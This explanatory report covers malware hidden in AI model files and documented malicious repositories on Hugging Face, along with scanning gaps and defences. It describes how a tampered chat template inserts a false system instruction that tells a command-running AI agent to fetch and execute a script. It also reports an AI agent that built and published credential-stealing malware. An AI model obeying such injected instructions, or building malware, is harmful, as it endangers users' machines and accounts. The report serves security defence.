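
| Where the payload is | 8-bit quantization | GrayShield | Reordering along both dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-order bits | Worked in tests | Proven for the bits it overwrites | Worked in every trial |
| Whole neurons | Not tested | Erases most payload bits | Expected to work |
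| Signs of weights | Not tested | No effect | Worked in every trial |
| Faint pattern across many weights | Reported to work, but disputed | Not tested | Worked in every trial |
| Order of the units | Expected to work | Not tested | Worked in a full test |

Reordering works against the most hiding methods, but it needs a tool written for each network design, and some designs have few units that can be swapped. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues also warn that attackers may find ways to store data without relying on the order of the weights. Any defence has to run before code supplied with the model can extract the payload.

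Sanitization can also remove data added for a good reason. Yakushev, Abud and colleagues (2026) study digital watermarks that owners read directly from a model's weights, and treat reordering as an attack on these watermarks.

Finally, sanitization changes the file's checksum, a short fingerprint calculated from its bytes. The sanitized file won't match the publisher's checksum, even if the original was clean. The user should therefore verify the original before sanitizing it, then record a new checksum for the sanitized copy.

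## What has been found in public model repositories

Attackers already use public model repositories to spread malware. In the best-documented cases, they put it in parts of the download other than the weights, and some of their "models" had no weights.

### Five malicious models on Hugging Face

On 26 November 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for Malspark, a security project. About 7% of them, or 226,310, held GGUF files. According to Local Model Watch's *Hugging FaceのGGUFモデルにマルウェア、テンプレート改ざんの手口* (2026), Düzgün read the beginning and end of the GGUF files without downloading whole models, and analysed 572,184 chat templates without running them. After a manual check to exclude samples that researchers had uploaded for testing, five malicious repositories remained, from two accounts.

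A chat template is a small program that turns a conversation into the text the model reads. It can add instructions that never appear in the chat window. *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, 2025) had described this danger 16 months earlier.

The first account, Mir2k, had published two "uncensored" language models. Each file contained a Windows remote access trojan after the last weight, which lets an attacker control a computer remotely. The trojan steals browser passwords, records keystrokes and mines cryptocurrency when the computer is idle. It takes up 11.47 MB. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) attributes about 10.25 MB of that to a bundled copy of Tor, which hides where internet traffic is going.

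Mir2k uploaded the files on 22 and 24 November with harmless templates, then changed the templates on 26 November. From then on, the models opened every reply with a command. If a user copied and ran the command, it extracted the trojan from the model file and started it. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) points out that loading the model or chatting with it did not start the trojan.

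The delay matters to anyone who checks models only once. On 25 November the templates would have passed inspection, although the trojan was already in both files. To detect it, a scanner had to find where the last weight ended and check for data after that point. Searching the last few kilobytes for a recognisable program would have missed both copies, because one was compressed and the other had half a megabyte of filler after it.

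The second account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small model with no malware in the file. When a user's message contained a common phrase, the template inserted a false system instruction. If an AI agent could run commands, the instruction told it to download and run a script. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

By 27 November, Mir2k's two models had 1,946 downloads and timdedid's three had 482, a total of 2,428. Düzgün calls these downloads "victims" in the headline, but nobody knows how many computers the attacks infected. One person can download a model several times, and people who downloaded Mir2k's files before 26 November got the trojan without the template that triggered it. Faisal reports that the total had reached 2,807 by 28 November.

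Local Model Watch notes that Hugging Face has not confirmed Düzgün's findings. However, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). A copy of timdedid's model was still available that day from Ollama, another service that distributes models.

### Fake models that steal credentials

On 24 November 2026, the software security company JFrog reported a different kind of attack. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes how an AI agent published what looked like an adapted version of a small Llama model. Instead of weights, the model's files contained a program for stealing passwords and access keys.

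The program could start in several ways. The model's settings pointed to custom Python code, which ran if the user had allowed code supplied with models to run. Loading either of two pickle files could also start the program. The chat template contained code too, but it could run only in software that processes templates without restrictions.

Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent's own test set off the program and published the agent's API key and database password. Five hours later, the same account published a second model, which had no weights. Hugging Face gave no warning about it. The company disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign that the program had reached a real victim.

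In May 2026, attackers used a similar disguise, a repository posing as an OpenAI release. It reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, according to The Hacker News (2026). The attackers may have inflated the download count to make the repository look trustworthy. Blockport's *Malicious loader code in Hugging Face repo posed as OpenAI* reports that the malicious code was in files beside the weights and fetched more code from the attackers' servers.

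Attackers can also use a repository simply to store files. TechRepublic's *Hugging Face Repositories Abused in New Android Malware Campaign* (2026) describes a campaign that used Hugging Face to host an Android trojan, which victims got through fake security apps.

### What these scans can miss

The GGUF repositories in Düzgün's scan held 2.56 petabytes of weights. A method that reads only the beginning and end of a file cannot find a payload in those weights, whether an attacker stored it in the low-order bits or in the order of the units. *c4nary*, a GGUF scanner on PyPI, cannot find one either, because it checks templates, settings and bundled code but does not read the values of the weights.

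Reading every weight would help only if the scanner could tell altered weights from clean ones. In tests, even Model X-Ray could detect only payloads far larger, relative to the model, than an attacker would need.

One hiding place that Düzgün demonstrated in the laboratory is easier to check. Some GGUF files store weights in blocks, and the loader multiplies all the numbers in a block by a shared scale. If the scale is zero, every weight in the block loads as zero whatever numbers the file contains, so those numbers can hold other data. Varied numbers in such a block are suspicious because they don't affect the model.

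None of the attacks reported by Malspark, JFrog and HiddenLayer (which found the fake OpenAI release) had a payload in the weights. But researchers have mostly looked outside the weights, so the known cases are weak evidence of how often attackers hide malware in weights.

Scans of public repositories offer some indirect evidence about malware hidden in weights. If the code that extracts a payload comes with the model, it is likely to be in a template, a script or a file that runs code on loading, all of which scanners check. Finding few malicious triggers therefore suggests that attacks that package the payload and extraction code together are rare, or at least that attackers have disguised the extraction code well. It is not evidence about attacks in which the extracting program reaches the computer separately, because the repository would then hold only what looks like an ordinary model.

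Published counts of dangerous models are also hard to compare because they count different things. *Canary*, an audit of 185,000 GGUF models, lists 24 malicious templates, compared with Düzgün's five repositories. Its count includes any template that secretly changes a model's output, even if no malware is involved. The Next Web (2026) reports that the security company Protect AI found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of more than four million models. A file can be unsafe because its format allows code to run, even if it contains no malicious code.

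### Would an attacker bother with the weights?

When EvilModel appeared in 2021, the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik doubted that it would help attackers much. An attacker who can run a program that extracts malware from a model may already control the computer, and then has less need to hide more malware there.

The objection is strongest against EvilModel, which assumes an extracting program is already in place. Hitaj and colleagues assume an attacker who can alter the model only before publishing it. They built a model file that extracts and starts its own payload when a popular machine-learning library loads it with default settings. Such an attacker gets one chance to run a small amount of code on a machine behind a firewall. Hiding the payload in the model lets that code start a large program without downloading it, and gets the program past checks that would otherwise recognise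 it.

Mir2k's attack shows that this advantage is real, since a large trojan reached users inside working models and antivirus software raised no alert. But Mir2k did this by adding bytes to the end of a file, which is much easier than altering weights. The AI agent in the JFrog case didn't need hidden storage, because its whole program fitted in ordinary Python files.

Attackers would have more reason to hide malware in the weights if repositories began rejecting GGUF files with extra bytes. Mir2k's trojan is about 92 million bits, or 11.5 MB. One of the two models has 9 billion weights, judging by its name, so storing one bit in each of about 1% of them would be enough to hold the trojan. Encoding it in the order of the units would not work, because that order can store only about 0.7 MB in Mistral 7B, a model of similar size. But GGUF models are often quantized, which leaves less room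 in each weight.

### Safer formats and loading

Whether loading a model can run code depends largely on the file format. Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024), in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, examined the 4,023 most downloaded of 555,755 model repositories on Hugging Face to see which formats they used and whether an attacker could exploit them. They concluded that the site hosts a wide range of potentially vulnerable models. They report a 2% margin of error, but that figure is valid only for a random sample, and popular models may well use different formats from the rest.

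They rate only safetensors as safe among the formats they compare, and the risk varies among the others. Loading a pickle file is enough to run its code. Their attack on ONNX, a format for moving models between programs, puts malicious code in the file's metadata, but the victim must also be tricked into loading that metadata or running a script that loads it.

A safetensors file contains tables of weights and a description of their layout, but no commands for the computer to run. Düzgün notes that the loader also rejects a file if the weights do not fill it exactly, which rules out Mir2k's method of adding a program at the end. But the format preserves every bit of every weight, including any that an attacker has changed. It also does not restrict the other files in the repository, such as scripts and chat templates.

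PyTorch's usual file format builds on pickle. In version 2.6, released in early 2025, PyTorch changed its loading function to accept only weights and a limited set of other data types by default. According to ThreatRoundup, this blocks the pickle files in the JFrog case. It also makes a self-extracting model like the one Hitaj and colleagues built much harder to use.

In April 2025, PyTorch's developers disclosed that a malicious file could run code in versions before 2.6 even with the restriction switched on. Users therefore need an up-to-date version as well as the right setting.

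Neither safetensors nor PyTorch's default prevents harm if the user allows a model to run its own Python code. ThreatRoundup advises against allowing this unless the user has read the code, and recommends pinning the exact version to download so that the publisher cannot change it later. For GGUF models, Local Model Watch suggests replacing the built-in chat template with one the user has checked. Nobody should run a command just because a model printed it, and an AI agent that can run commands should not have access to a computer with valuable accounts.

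Hugging Face also scans models itself, but its scanning has gaps. Its Picklescan tool checks for functions on a list of dangerous ones, so it can miss those that aren't listed. ReversingLabs also found that the tool could not properly scan damaged pickle files. heise online's report *Hugging Face* describes two malicious models that the site's scanners did not mark as unsafe. KIberblick reports that the site's virus scan covers only files smaller than 2 GB. A model with 9 billion weights exceeds that limit even at two bits per weight.

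### Checksums, signatures and official advice

If a downloaded model's checksum matches the one the publisher announced, the model is almost certainly the file the publisher meant to share. A digital signature also links the file to its publisher. The publisher signs the file with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed this exact file.

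Neither a signature nor a checksum proves that a file is harmless. Mir2k could have signed both models and published correct checksums for them. An honest publisher could also adapt someone else's model and sign the result without knowing that it contained a payload. Signatures are more useful against impersonation. The people behind the fake OpenAI release could not have produced a valid OpenAI signature without OpenAI's key, but this protects only users who know to expect a signature and check it.

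Checksums can also identify known malware under a new name. KIberblick recognised the file on Ollama because its checksum matched one Düzgün had published. Staying on a recorded version protects users from later changes, too. Someone who had stayed on Mir2k's first version would not have received the altered template, though the trojan would still have been on their disk.

Official guidance treats a downloaded model much like any other outside software. Wood and Stringer note that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of security risks, includes supply-chain attacks in its top ten for language-model applications. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released the first full version of its model-signing tool in 2025. In *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), the US National Security Agency and its partners advise organisations to check the origin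 and integrity of models and to inspect imported ones in a secure, separate environment before using them.

A separate environment with no valuable passwords or keys and little internet access can limit the damage from a payload that scanners have missed. Blocking unfamiliar websites may not be enough, because the program in the JFrog case sent stolen data to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face, which a server for AI models may need to reach. ThreatRoundup therefore advises organisations to let such servers download from Hugging Face but not upload to it.
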